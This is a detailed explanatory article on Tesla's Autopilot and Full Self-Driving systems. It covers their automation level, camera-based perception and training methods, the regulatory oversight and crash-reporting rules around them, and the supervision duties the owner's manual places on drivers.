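# Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: Perception, Driver Supervision and Responsibility

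## The products and the driver's role

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance packages for Tesla's electric cars. When either is switched on, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, now using only camera images. Neither makes the car autonomous, so a person must sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. That person is as responsible for the driving as any other driver.

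Tesla released the first Autopilot software in 2015 and opened a beta version of FSD, which could drive on city streets, to a small group of American owners in 2020. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and in 2024 it moved FSD to a neural network trained to turn camera images into driving commands. In 2026 it started carrying taxi passengers without an employee on board, but customers' cars still need a driver.

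### What the software does and what a buyer gets

Autopilot, the simpler package, has two parts, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control matches the speed of the car in front, and Autosteer keeps the car centred in its lane. Together they can follow traffic on a motorway for an hour, but basic Autopilot does not follow a route, so the driver has to take the exit.

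FSD follows a route to a destination the driver enters. After the driver taps a button on the touchscreen, the car changes lanes, takes the correct fork, stops at junctions, makes turns and goes round roundabouts. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, the driver can engage FSD on any type of road at any speed below 85 mph, and can end it by braking or taking over the steering. The package also parks the car, and its Summon feature brings the car across a parking lot to its owner. Tesla tells owners on the same page that they are responsible for the car's speed and control whether FSD is on or off.

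The names have changed more than the driver's duties. Tesla called the city-street software FSD Beta until 2024 and has called it FSD (Supervised) in the United States since then. In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in October 2026, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the old name (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). This could cause new confusion, because Tesla's Irish website also offers a lesser package called Tesla Assisted Driving Basic. That package includes motorway lane changes, parking aids and a beta feature that stops the car at traffic lights. Tesla still lists steering on city streets as an upcoming feature of the package.

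The driver-assistance features available to Tesla buyers in late 2026 depend on the country. CBT News reports that Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new cars in the United States and Canada on 22 January 2026. New cars there come with cruise control but no lane-keeping, so a buyer who wants the car to steer needs FSD, which Tesla has sold only by subscription since February 2026. In Ireland, Autopilot with Autosteer was still standard in early December 2026.

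The American change has pushed most new buyers towards the larger package. *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* (Stumpf) gives the October 2026 price as $99 a month and reports Tesla's figure that three quarters of its North American deliveries in the third quarter included FSD, up from 55% in the second. Tesla counted 1.74 million FSD subscriptions worldwide, including people who bought the package outright in earlier years; about half of the total pay monthly. None of these customers' cars may drive unsupervised. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla is targeting the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving, and only for cars that owners add to its robotaxi fleet.

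### One drive at different levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same scale. The easiest way to understand the levels is to imagine the same trip, such as a half-hour drive home from work in light rain, at each level.

At Level 1 the car controls either the speed or the steering. A new Tesla in the United States is Level 1 without a subscription, because the cruise control adjusts the speed to keep a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers.

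Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 systems, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. If a mattress slides off a pickup truck ahead and the car does not brake, the driver may have to notice and brake without any alert, because a Level 2 system need not warn the driver that it has missed something. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) states that the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task".

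Level 3 lets the driver stop watching under some conditions, on the understanding that he or she takes over when the system asks.

At Level 4, the person on the drive home is a passenger and may sleep. The system monitors the road and has to respond to the mattress. If the rain becomes too heavy for the system, it also has to bring the car to a safe stop, because there may be no one ready to take the wheel. A Level 5 system would do all this on every road and in all conditions. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems because each performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

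An automation level describes how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system, so it is a poor measure of how well the car drives. FSD could complete the trip home on fifty evenings in a row without the driver touching anything and still be Level 2, because the driver remains responsible for watching the road and intervening if the system misses a hazard, such as a mattress in the lane. Conversely, under NHTSA's order, a prototype intended to become an automated driving system already counts as one, even with a safety operator inside.

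Every system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Autosteer's domain is narrow. Tesla says Autosteer is for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and advises against using it on very sharp turns or where the markings are faded. FSD's domain is far wider because Tesla also offers it for residential and city streets. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi can rely on the system alone within its domain, but the driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise the system even there.

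### Three ways to misread a road

A system that drives from camera images can get the scene wrong in three ways. In a missed detection, it fails to register something in the scene. For example, the car may drive on as if the lane were empty when a grey trailer stands across the road at dusk. In a false detection, it registers something that is not there. The car may then brake hard for the shadow of a bridge on an open motorway, which drivers call phantom braking. In a misclassification, it mistakes one kind of thing for another, such as a red light for a green one.

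Drivers have to handle missed detections and phantom braking differently. When the system fails to detect a trailer, the car does nothing unusual, so a driver who isn't watching the road gets no warning. Phantom braking is impossible to overlook, but by the time the driver notices it, the car behind may be very close.

A car can detect a red light correctly and still pull away. Owners' complaints to NHTSA include cases in which FSD failed to stay stopped at a red light and cases in which it displayed the wrong signal. When a car moves into a junction on red, the driver may find it hard to tell whether the system misread the light or read it correctly and went anyway.

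### Who can do what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is part of the US Department of Transportation. It can demand documents and crash reports from manufacturers, investigate suspected defects and seek recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate agency that reconstructs individual crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or require companies to follow its recommendations.

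Neither agency approves a car before it goes on sale. An American manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if something appears to be wrong. Tesla can therefore send a new version of FSD to American owners without first showing a federal agency that it drives well.

In Europe an authority has to grant type approval first. For FSD that authority was the RDW, the Dutch vehicle agency, which examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads before approving it on 10 April 2026. The RDW stated explicitly that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, the agency wrote that it continues to monitor the system on the road.

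The Dutch approval was provisional and did not cover the whole European Union. In June, the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) said it was assessing the system on the basis of the Dutch decision, with particular attention to Finnish conditions. Finland approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026).

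American regulators learn mostly from problems on the road after release, while European regulators collect test results before release, when there have been few crashes involving customers. Much of the American record is public.

### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts from owner complaints, manufacturers' crash reports and press coverage. If these suggest a pattern, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, which establishes how often the problem occurs and how dangerous it is. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) is a preliminary evaluation, opened on 7 October 2025, that covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. The office had reports of cars running red lights or steering into oncoming lanes with FSD engaged.

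In the document opening its investigation of FSD, NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law, but asks whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that supervision cannot work. The investigators are therefore to examine what warning drivers received, how much time they had to respond, and how well FSD detects traffic lights, lane markings and wrong-way signs. A manufacturer cannot answer these questions by saying that the driver should have been watching.

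After a preliminary evaluation, the office either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, in which its engineers test vehicles and review more detailed data from the company. An open investigation at either stage does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. If the engineers conclude that there is a safety defect, NHTSA asks for a recall. A company that refuses faces a formal decision and an order, which it can contest in court, but most companies agree to a recall before then. A manufacturer can also recall its cars at any stage, and it must by law report any safety defect it discovers. For driving software, the remedy is usually an over-the-air update, so a recalled Tesla may not need to go to a workshop.

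### Which crashes reach the public record

NHTSA receives many of the crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the manufacturers it names to report certain crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash.

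The 30-second window matters because drivers often grab the wheel at the last moment, which switches the system off. Without it, a crash in which FSD steered towards a barrier and the driver took over one second before impact would count as manual driving. The window also includes crashes that the software may have had nothing to do with, such as one in which a driver switches FSD off and hits a parked van through inattention 25 seconds later. An attempt to engage the system counts as engagement even if the car rejected it. A report under the order therefore establishes that the system was on at the time of the crash or shortly before it, or that the driver had tried to turn it on, but not what caused the crash.

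Driverless cars have to meet a stricter standard than supervised ones.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Level 2 (a customer's car on Autopilot or FSD) | Automated driving system (a driverless taxi) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
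| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the following month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the following month, if no other vehicle was involved or the taxi did the striking |

If a driverless taxi scrapes a bollard, the crash enters the federal record, but the same scrape by a customer's Tesla with FSD engaged does not. The crash totals for driverless taxis and customers' Teslas therefore can't be compared directly, because they count different kinds of event.

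The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it has not yet verified the information. Late or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company may ask it to withhold the entries from which an outsider would learn most about the software: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash.

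Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, the highest monthly figure so far. This figure cannot be used to judge whether the systems are more or less dangerous than an unaided driver, because it does not include the miles driven. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA called the order an early-warning mechanism and wrote that it had not designed the order for normalised comparisons. The agency is keeping the order in its present form and plans to turn it into a permanent rule.

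### The kinds of evidence

Crash reports are one of several sources of evidence. Tesla's own disclosures are the best account of how the software is meant to work, but outsiders can check only part of them. An NTSB reconstruction can establish what the car and driver did second by second, but only in one crash, chosen because it was serious. Defect investigations gather dozens or hundreds of cases and can reveal a pattern. Because they start from suspected problems, they cannot show how often those problems occur. Researchers can repeat a situation on a test track until they know how a car responds, but this does not show how often drivers meet that situation. Crash rates cover billions of miles, but the cars, roads and drivers being compared are seldom alike. Approval decisions record what an authority accepted before sale. Courts decide who pays and whether an advertisement misled, based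 on the evidence the parties bring, and a jury can hold Tesla partly liable for a crash without determining how well its camera-based perception works.

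## How the cars perceive the road, from Tesla's disclosures

Most of what outsiders know about the perception software comes from talks by Tesla's engineers, the company's release notes and a few of its patents. The engineers explained the 2021 to 2023 designs in unusual detail, partly because they were recruiting. They showed clips they had picked and gave almost no error rates. The talks are therefore good evidence of how the software works, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails.

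### Cameras and computers

A Hardware 3 car has eight 1.2-megapixel cameras, according to Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, a conference talk by the engineer who now leads Tesla's AI team. The cameras cover the full circle around the car at 36 images a second, and the car's computer can perform 144 trillion operations a second. A Hardware 4 car has seven or eight cameras, depending on the model, each with about 5 megapixels, according to Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*.

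Each car has two driving chips with separate power supplies, and each chip runs a copy of the neural network. Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the copies check each other and that if one chip fails, the other can keep driving. While both chips work, Tesla also uses both for extra computing power, so a car that has lost one presumably drives with a less capable system. The second chip doesn't protect against a bad image, because both chips depend on the same cameras.

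Tesla's design is camera-only in the sense that it uses neither radar nor lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The network's inputs also include the car's speed and acceleration, the route, maps and sound, according to Elluswamy's 2026 list.

### From eight images to one scene

A Tesla running the 2021 software might be waiting to turn left at a crossroads, with a long lorry beside it and a cyclist ahead about to pass behind a van. Each camera delivers a new image of 1,280 by 960 pixels every 28 milliseconds. In *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Karpathy, Elluswamy and colleagues explained what the software did with these images. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's vision team, presented the perception part.

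The software first corrects for slight differences in where the cameras point on each car. It warps each image into the view of a standard virtual camera, so the network receives the same geometry from every Tesla.

A shared image network then turns each picture into grids of numbers called features. Fine grids hold the detail of small patches, while coarse grids summarise most of the picture, and the network combines them. Karpathy gave the example of a small, unclear patch far down a motorway, which might be anything on its own but is much more likely to be a car because it sits at the road's vanishing point.

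In the earliest version Karpathy described, several smaller networks, called heads, took these features directly as input. One head detected traffic lights, another lanes, and another vehicles. The vehicle head laid a grid over the image and predicted whether there was a car at each position and, if so, its size and type. Tesla called this arrangement a HydraNet. Sharing the image network saved computing power, and engineers could retrain the traffic-light head without retesting the lane head.

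This worked for following a lane on the motorway but failed in parking lots when Tesla began work on Smart Summon. The heads marked kerbs accurately in each image, but the hand-written program that mapped them onto the ground around the car put many in the wrong place, because the conversion needs a very accurate distance for every pixel. Large vehicles were also a problem. The lorry at the crossroads might span five of the eight images, with no camera capturing all of it, and five partial detections are hard to merge into one lorry.

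Tesla's solution was to merge the images inside the network. The network sets up an overhead grid of the area around the car and calculates which image patches are relevant to each cell. The known camera angles give only a rough answer, because the road may slope, or a van may block the direct view of a kerb so that the best evidence is in another part of the image. The network therefore uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to score every image patch against every cell and give the best matches the most weight. The heads then read from the merged grid instead of the separate images. Their output, which Tesla calls the vector space, is a three-dimensional description of kerbs, lane lines, signs, traffic lights and vehicles, with positions and speeds.

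### Memory across frames

A single set of images does not show whether the van is parked or moving, and once the cyclist is behind it, no camera can detect the cyclist. The 2021 software therefore stored features from earlier moments in two queues. It added features to one queue about every 27 milliseconds and to the other each time the car had travelled a fixed distance.

The distance queue keeps earlier observations available while the car is stopped. Suppose an arrow on the road 50 metres back marked the current lane as a turning lane. During a long red light, newer entries would push the arrow out of a queue based on time alone. Nothing is added to the distance queue while the car is stopped, so the arrow stays in it.

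A video module combined the stored features with the current ones. In one clip from *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a passing car briefly hid two others. The network that used single frames lost them, while the network with memory kept them in place. The network is still predicting where hidden objects are, so a cyclist who stops or turns round behind a van will not be where it predicts.

### Space that is filled, whatever fills it

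The vehicle and pedestrian heads could only detect kinds of object that Tesla had defined. Elluswamy described a pickup truck in Tesla's testing that looked like a fence. The network for moving objects detected it as a truck while it was moving, but stopped detecting it after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. The misclassification had led to a missed detection, so a planner relying on that network would have treated the space as free.

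The occupancy network detects objects without having to identify them. It divides the space around the car into small blocks and uses all eight cameras together to estimate the probability that each block is filled and how the filled blocks are moving. Without the motion estimate, the car would brake for the vehicle in front on a motorway as if it were a wall. In 2022 each calculation took less than 10 milliseconds.

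Tesla had tried simpler methods, such as labelling each pixel as drivable or not and estimating a distance for each pixel. Both gave poor results at long range, where a few pixels near the horizon cover a long stretch of road. The distance estimates also made straight walls look wavy and could not represent a kerb hidden behind a car.

Filled space is not always an obstacle. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* named smoke and flying paper as hard cases, since a car can drive through both. The network also needs some trace of an object in the images. If a pale trailer blends into a bright sky, dropping object categories does not make it easier to detect.

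### Lanes, then a plan

Lanes fork and merge, traffic hides them, and people can disagree about whether a wide strip of road is one lane or two. If one lane is 60% likely and two lanes 40%, a network that averages the possibilities will draw a blur that matches no real road. By 2023 Tesla's network was generating lanes piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. Elluswamy explained that this makes the network produce either one lane or two.

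In the modular design, a separate planner received the finished scene and chose the car's position, speed and acceleration for the next 10 to 15 seconds. It first compared thousands of rough manoeuvres, such as changing lane before or after a neighbouring car, and picked one based on safety, comfort and progress towards an upcoming turn. It then smoothed the chosen path. The planner also made plans for other road users. On a narrow street with parked cars, for example, it estimated whether an oncoming driver had room to pull over and was slowing enough to do so.

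Tesla was already moving parts of motion planning into neural networks. At *Tesla AI Day 2021*, Elluswamy showed a simplified parking problem in which a standard search examined about 400,000 possibilities before finding the space. Adding a navigation route cut this to 22,000, and using a trained network to identify promising moves cut it to 288. Two years later, Elluswamy described motion planning as another task for the network.

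### One network from images to controls

Version 12 of FSD replaced the city-street software with a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips. The change removed more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). The network takes in images and other data and outputs steering and acceleration. No separate program now receives a list of objects, such as a lorry, a van and a cyclist at a crossroads.

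In 2025, Elluswamy gave several reasons for the change. One was that human preferences are hard to write as rules. He gave the example of a car that meets a large puddle on a two-way road. Normally the car should stay out of the oncoming lane, but if the road ahead is visibly empty, driving around the puddle is sensible. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane, for every speed and sightline. Another reason was that information is lost between perception and planning. A perception module that passes on "pedestrian, 20 metres" may leave out that the object could equally be a post. He also said that a single network takes the same time for every calculation, whereas modular software slows down in complicated scenes.

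The drawback is a much harder learning problem. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of video amounts to roughly two billion tokens, the units a network processes. From these, the network must derive about two tokens, for steering and acceleration. The estimate is plausible, since seven 5-megapixel cameras recording 36 images a second produce about 38 billion pixels in 30 seconds, or about 19 pixels per token. With so much input, a network can easily learn a false connection, such as one between moving branches and the need to brake.

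End-to-end software is also harder to diagnose, but Elluswamy said the same network can still output occupied space, vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can explain its actions in words. It can also build a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene that engineers can rotate and inspect. Tesla uses these outputs in training and debugging, but only the control commands drive the car. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy compared the extra outputs to reasoning traces, in which an engineer can find the step that went wrong.

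That comparison needs caution when the car runs an end-to-end network. The modular planner worked from the detected red light, so an engineer could check whether the detection or the plan had failed. An end-to-end network computes its traffic-light output and steering command from shared features, but the command need not depend on the traffic-light output. A correct red light on the screen therefore does not explain why a car pulled away.

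Later versions enlarged this design. Version 13, in December 2024, used the full resolution of Hardware 4's cameras and was trained on 4.2 times as much data with five times the computation. It also halved the delay between light reaching the camera and the car responding, according to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024). Version 14 moved navigation and routing into the network (Tesla North, *Tesla 2025.32.8.15 Release Notes*, 2025). By June 2026, FSD, Summon and the robotaxis all used one model, and Tesla attributed a 20% faster reaction time to rewritten supporting software (Tessie, *Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026).

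Version 15 reached its first customers in November 2026. Its network has about 10 billion parameters (adjustable values), up from about 1 billion, according to Elluswamy in 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026). Touretzky reported in *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022) that all the networks in a Tesla that year had one billion parameters combined. Tesla trained the new image-processing part on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robot, Optimus. The company says this version is better at recognizing potholes, small animals and debris.

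Tesla also advertises a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something serious. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no starting figure. The improvement could be from one intervention every 40 miles to one every 1,000, or from one every 4,000 miles to one every 100,000. A driver could reasonably stay tense in the first case but would struggle to stay alert in the second.

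### How Tesla trains the network

Most driving is uneventful, so more clips of it would teach the network little. Tesla therefore installs triggers in customers' cars, small programs that save a clip when something useful happens. A trigger may detect a particular scene or a mismatch between what the network predicted and what happened.

Tesla has also used shadow mode, in which a new network runs in a customer's car without controlling it. If the driver brakes for a deer and the network would not have, engineers can use the case for training. Karpathy presented the method in 2019. A viewer's summary in kiddz's forum thread *Tesla Live Stream* describes a loop in which Tesla collects examples, trains a network, tests it silently in the fleet and starts again. Shadow mode does not test how the network would handle the results of its own decisions. If the network would have let the car drift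 half a metre to the left, the driver still keeps it in the middle, so the next image looks normal.

The clips used in the modular design needed labels, the correct answers that a network is trained to reproduce. Tesla first bought labels from an outside company, then hired more than 1,000 labellers of its own. They began by drawing outlines on single images, but later marked each object once in a three-dimensional reconstruction, and software copied the label into every camera view.

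Tesla also used large networks on its servers to label clips of 45 seconds to a minute automatically. These networks could look at later frames, so they could check a van's speed against where it was a second later, whereas a car on the road has to estimate the speed from past frames. They could also follow a cyclist who passed behind the van and reappeared, then label the hidden stretch correctly. For road layouts, Tesla aligned clips from several cars that had passed the same place. One patent describes using distances measured by radar or a similar sensor as labels for camera images, so that the network learns to estimate distance from the image alone.

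Tesla's early camera-only networks lost track of the vehicle ahead when snow fell off a truck and blocked the view. Tesla collected clips of similar moments from its fleet, and its automatic system labelled 10,000 of them within a week. According to *Tesla AI Day 2021*, the engineers did this for 200 conditions. The effort to remove radar produced more than 10 billion labels from two and a half million clips.

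Some events, such as people running along a motorway with a dog, are too rare to collect. Tesla built simulated scenes of these events, and every label is known because the software placed every object. By August 2021, the networks in its cars had trained on about 300 million simulated images.

End-to-end training depends less on such labels, since a network can learn what to do from the recorded actions of human drivers. But Elluswamy said that a network can predict recorded driving extremely well and still drive poorly. One well-known reason is that small errors add up. If a car drifts towards the kerb, its cameras soon capture a view that is rare in recordings of careful drivers.

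Tesla uses a second network as a simulator. It generates the next images for all eight cameras from the recent images and a chosen action, and the driving network responds to them. Engineers can use the simulator to replay an old mistake with newer software. In one example, a car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the newer software left more room in the same scene. Engineers can also alter an ordinary motorway clip so that a car suddenly cuts in.

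The simulator allows reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives a score for the result. According to the June 2026 release notes in Tessie, this method improved the handling of complicated traffic lights and small animals, using difficult examples from the fleet. Because the simulator learns from the same fleet as the driving network, both may be weak in the same situations. For example, if few clips contain a certain kind of roadworks, the simulator may get it wrong when the driving network needs practice with it.

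### What one pixel is worth

A camera records direction and brightness but not distance. The simplest way to judge distance is by size, and a short calculation gives an idea of how hard this is:

pixels across an object = focal length in pixels × width of the object ÷ distance

A hypothetical camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 50-degree view would have a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. In that image, a car 1.8 metres wide would span about 49 pixels at 50 metres and 16 at 150 metres.

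If the software mismeasures the width by one pixel, the distance estimate is off by about 1 metre at 50 metres, which hardly matters. At 150 metres it is off by 9 or 10 metres, because the error grows with the square of the distance. A 5-megapixel camera with the same field of view has about twice as many pixels across, which would roughly halve the error at 150 metres.

Speed is even harder to estimate. If a Tesla approaches a stopped car at 30 metres a second (67 mph), the gap shrinks by 0.8 metres between one frame and the next. At 150 metres, the stopped car grows in the image by less than a tenth of a pixel per frame, far too little to measure reliably. After a full second it has grown by about four pixels. Several frames therefore give a much better estimate than two, but the Tesla travels 30 metres in that second.

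Averaging across frames reduces only random errors. If the software assumes a vehicle is 1.8 metres wide and it is actually 2 metres wide, the distance estimate will be 10% too short in every frame. Other information in the image can correct this. The point where the tyres meet the road gives a second estimate, which depends on the slope of the road but not on the vehicle's width. Lane markings and the recognised type of vehicle also help. A trained network can combine all of these without a programmer writing the formula, and it can locate edges to within a fraction of a pixel. The calculation shows why distant, stationary objects are difficult for cameras, but because a network can make these improvements, it is not an estimate of Tesla's actual error.

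### Radar, lidar and the camera-only decision

Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, the short-range parking sensors in the bumpers, in 2022. The occupancy network replaced the ultrasonic sensors, but the first cars without them temporarily lacked some parking features.

The main technical argument for removing radar was that video had become good enough. Karpathy showed a clip in which the video network's speed estimates nearly matched the radar measurements, while estimates from single frames were much worse. The clip supports using several frames, but it covers one vehicle in one situation and provides little evidence about performance in fog or when the cameras miss an object entirely.

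Tesla also argued that its radar did harm. The radar measured distance and speed well but height poorly, so a bridge over the motorway could resemble a stopped vehicle in the lane. The car braked for the bridge if the software relied on the radar, but software that learned to ignore such signals might also ignore a stopped truck. Musk repeated the general point in 2025, saying that lidar and radar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to use when they disagree.

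Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse, so its error does not grow with the square of the distance, as it does in the pixel calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* explains that cameras have narrowed lidar's advantage in measuring distance. In 2019 the researcher Kilian Weinberger and colleagues converted camera-based distance estimates into point clouds like those lidar produces, which made the estimates considerably more useful. Karpathy said that Tesla used a similar technique. Two cameras can also measure distance by comparing their views, but Weinberger thought that Tesla's front cameras were too close together for this and that its network had probably learned to estimate distance from visual cues.

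Radar measures relative speed directly and works in darkness and fog. Defenders of radar say the strongest reason to keep it is that it fails at different times from cameras. Suppose cameras miss one obstacle in 1,000 and radar misses one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both miss only one obstacle in 100,000. The software can brake when either sensor detects something, which causes more false alarms, or it can weigh the two readings by how reliable each sensor is in the current conditions.

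Conflicts between sensors are therefore a real engineering problem, as Tesla says, but removing a sensor does not resolve the uncertainty. If the camera shows an empty lane and the radar detects an obstacle, one of them is wrong. Without the radar, the software has no warning that the camera might be wrong. Modern radar also measures height better than the units Tesla removed, which weakens the bridge example.

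Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines cameras with lidar and radar and carries passengers without a driver, so conflicts between sensors have not prevented driverless operation. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's camera-only taxis were running unsupervised in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026, so lidar is not necessary for every driverless service. There is still dispute over how often each design fails in rare conditions, and whether the difference justifies the cost of the additional sensors.

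### "Direct photon counting"

When asked about sun glare on an earnings call in April 2025, Musk said Tesla's cameras do not have the problem people imagine. An ordinary camera runs the sensor's measurements through an image processor, which produces a picture that looks right to people but can wash out near the sun. Tesla skips this step and feeds the measurements to the network, a method Musk called direct photon counting.

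The name is imprecise, because a conventional image sensor, the type in Tesla's cars, collects the electric charge that light produces and converts it to a number rather than counting individual photons. But the idea behind the name is sound, and it fits the 12-bit camera data that Karpathy described in 2021. Twelve bits allow 4,096 levels of brightness, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit picture.

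If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a dark wall near a low sun, the sensor might record the coat at level 40 and the wall at level 46. Compressing the image evenly into 256 levels would make both the same shade, and the pedestrian's outline would disappear. A network that works from the original values can still use the difference. Real image processors preserve dark areas better than this, so the practical gain is smaller, but skipping them can still preserve detail and save time.

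The method cannot recover light that the sensor never measured properly. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, a white van and the sun behind it give the same number. Dirt or a raindrop on the glass spreads sunlight over other parts of the image before it reaches the sensor. Fog scatters light on its way to the car, and at night there may be too little light to distinguish an object from random noise. In 2022, Elluswamy listed glare, dirt and raindrops as sources of bad artefacts when Tesla reconstructed scenes from camera images. Tesla has published no test of the same network with and without the image processor. NHTSA has investigated FSD crashes in glare and fog.

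### What Tesla has not published

The structure of the current network is largely unknown. Tesla has not disclosed how many seconds of video the network uses, at what resolution each part of the image reaches the later stages, or how strongly the extra outputs influence the controls. Elluswamy described his 30-second example as an illustration, not the exact configuration.

Error rates would be more useful to a driver than a description of the network's architecture. Tesla has not published how often the network misses a pedestrian at night, a motorcycle at 100 metres or a stopped truck in rain. It also has not published a rate of phantom braking, or separate results for Hardware 3 and Hardware 4. An average error rate over all objects would not be enough, because a network that detects nearly every car may still miss many of the rarer objects that fall onto roads.

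In 2021 Tesla was running more than a million evaluations a week on over 3,000 driving computers, according to *Tesla AI Day 2021*, and Elluswamy has since called evaluation the most difficult part of the work. But Tesla has not released the test scenes, the pass marks or the results. It has also not shown how well success in its simulator predicts success on the road, which an outsider would need to know before relying on the simulated miles.

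## What the driver must do and how the car checks

Tesla publishes no error rates for its perception software, but its owner's manual lists many situations in which the driver should expect mistakes. The manual also describes the driver's duties and how the car checks that the driver is paying attention. Its wording varies by country and software version, so Tesla refers owners to the copy on their car's touchscreen.

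### The driver's duties

In the US manual, Tesla tells the FSD driver "You are driving Model S at all times" and asks for particular care at blind corners, junctions and narrow roads. The driver must also decide at every junction whether the car should stop or go. Tesla warns drivers never to assume that FSD will stop at a given place, and says that in rare cases it may not slow down or stop properly for a traffic light or stop sign.

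The driver has to keep watching the road, not just react when the car makes a mistake. Suppose a car on FSD starts to move while the light is still red. A driver who has been watching the light can brake at once, but one who looks up only when the car moves must first find the right signal and check whether it has changed. By then the car may be in the path of crossing traffic.

The car's screen shows vehicles, pedestrians and kerbs, but Tesla says FSD also uses camera data that the screen may leave out. A cyclist who doesn't appear on the screen may therefore still affect how the car drives.

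The driver can end FSD by braking, steering or pressing a button on the steering wheel. Tesla recommends practising with the button away from other traffic. Pressing the accelerator does not end FSD. Tesla suggests a light press when the car hesitates at a junction, but it warns in the Dutch-market manual that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles or respond to traffic signals. Dutch drivers must also watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can use FSD. The US instructions do not include this step.

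Before setting off, the driver should check that the cameras are clean and the maps up to date. The US manual also rules out FSD with a trailer or bike rack attached. Version 15 relaxes this rule with a Bike Rack Mode. Nedelea reports that the driver has to park the car in this mode.

### Where Tesla expects mistakes

Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* has separate lists for cruise control, Autosteer and FSD. Some of the entries are about the same situations:

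| Situation | Cruise control | Autosteer | FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle or object ahead | May not brake, especially above 50 mph, if the object is partly in the lane or the car in front moves out of the way and reveals it | Will not steer around an object partly in the lane and may not stop for one that blocks it | Driver may have to intervene for debris, or for rare objects such as cargo or open doors sticking out from vehicles |
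| Glare | Particularly unlikely to work as intended | Particularly unlikely to work as intended | Direct sun can significantly degrade performance |
| Heavy rain, snow or fog | Driver should not use it if the weather makes a steady speed unsuitable | Particularly unlikely to work as intended | Can significantly degrade performance |
| Roadworks | No specific warning | Driver should not use it | Driver may have to intervene |
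| Pedestrians and cyclists | Can detect them, but the driver should never rely on it to slow down enough | Driver should not use it where they may be present | Driver may have to intervene |

The 50 mph warning matters most when the Tesla is following another vehicle. If a Tesla is behind a van at 65 mph and the van changes lane to reveal a stopped car 60 metres ahead, the Tesla will reach that car in about two seconds. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 50 metres, so the driver has about a third of a second to start braking, which is too little for most people. A driver can supervise this safely only by keeping a longer gap or looking past the van for trouble.

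The FSD list has no equivalent warning about speed, but Tesla describes the list as a fraction of the possible problems, so the omission is not evidence that FSD handles stopped vehicles better.

Several of Tesla's warnings about Autosteer cover where not to use it, while those about FSD, which Tesla offers for nearly all roads, mostly cover when the driver should expect to intervene. A driver who follows the manual switches Autosteer off before roadworks, but may keep FSD on and must then keep judging whether the car is interpreting the temporary layout correctly.

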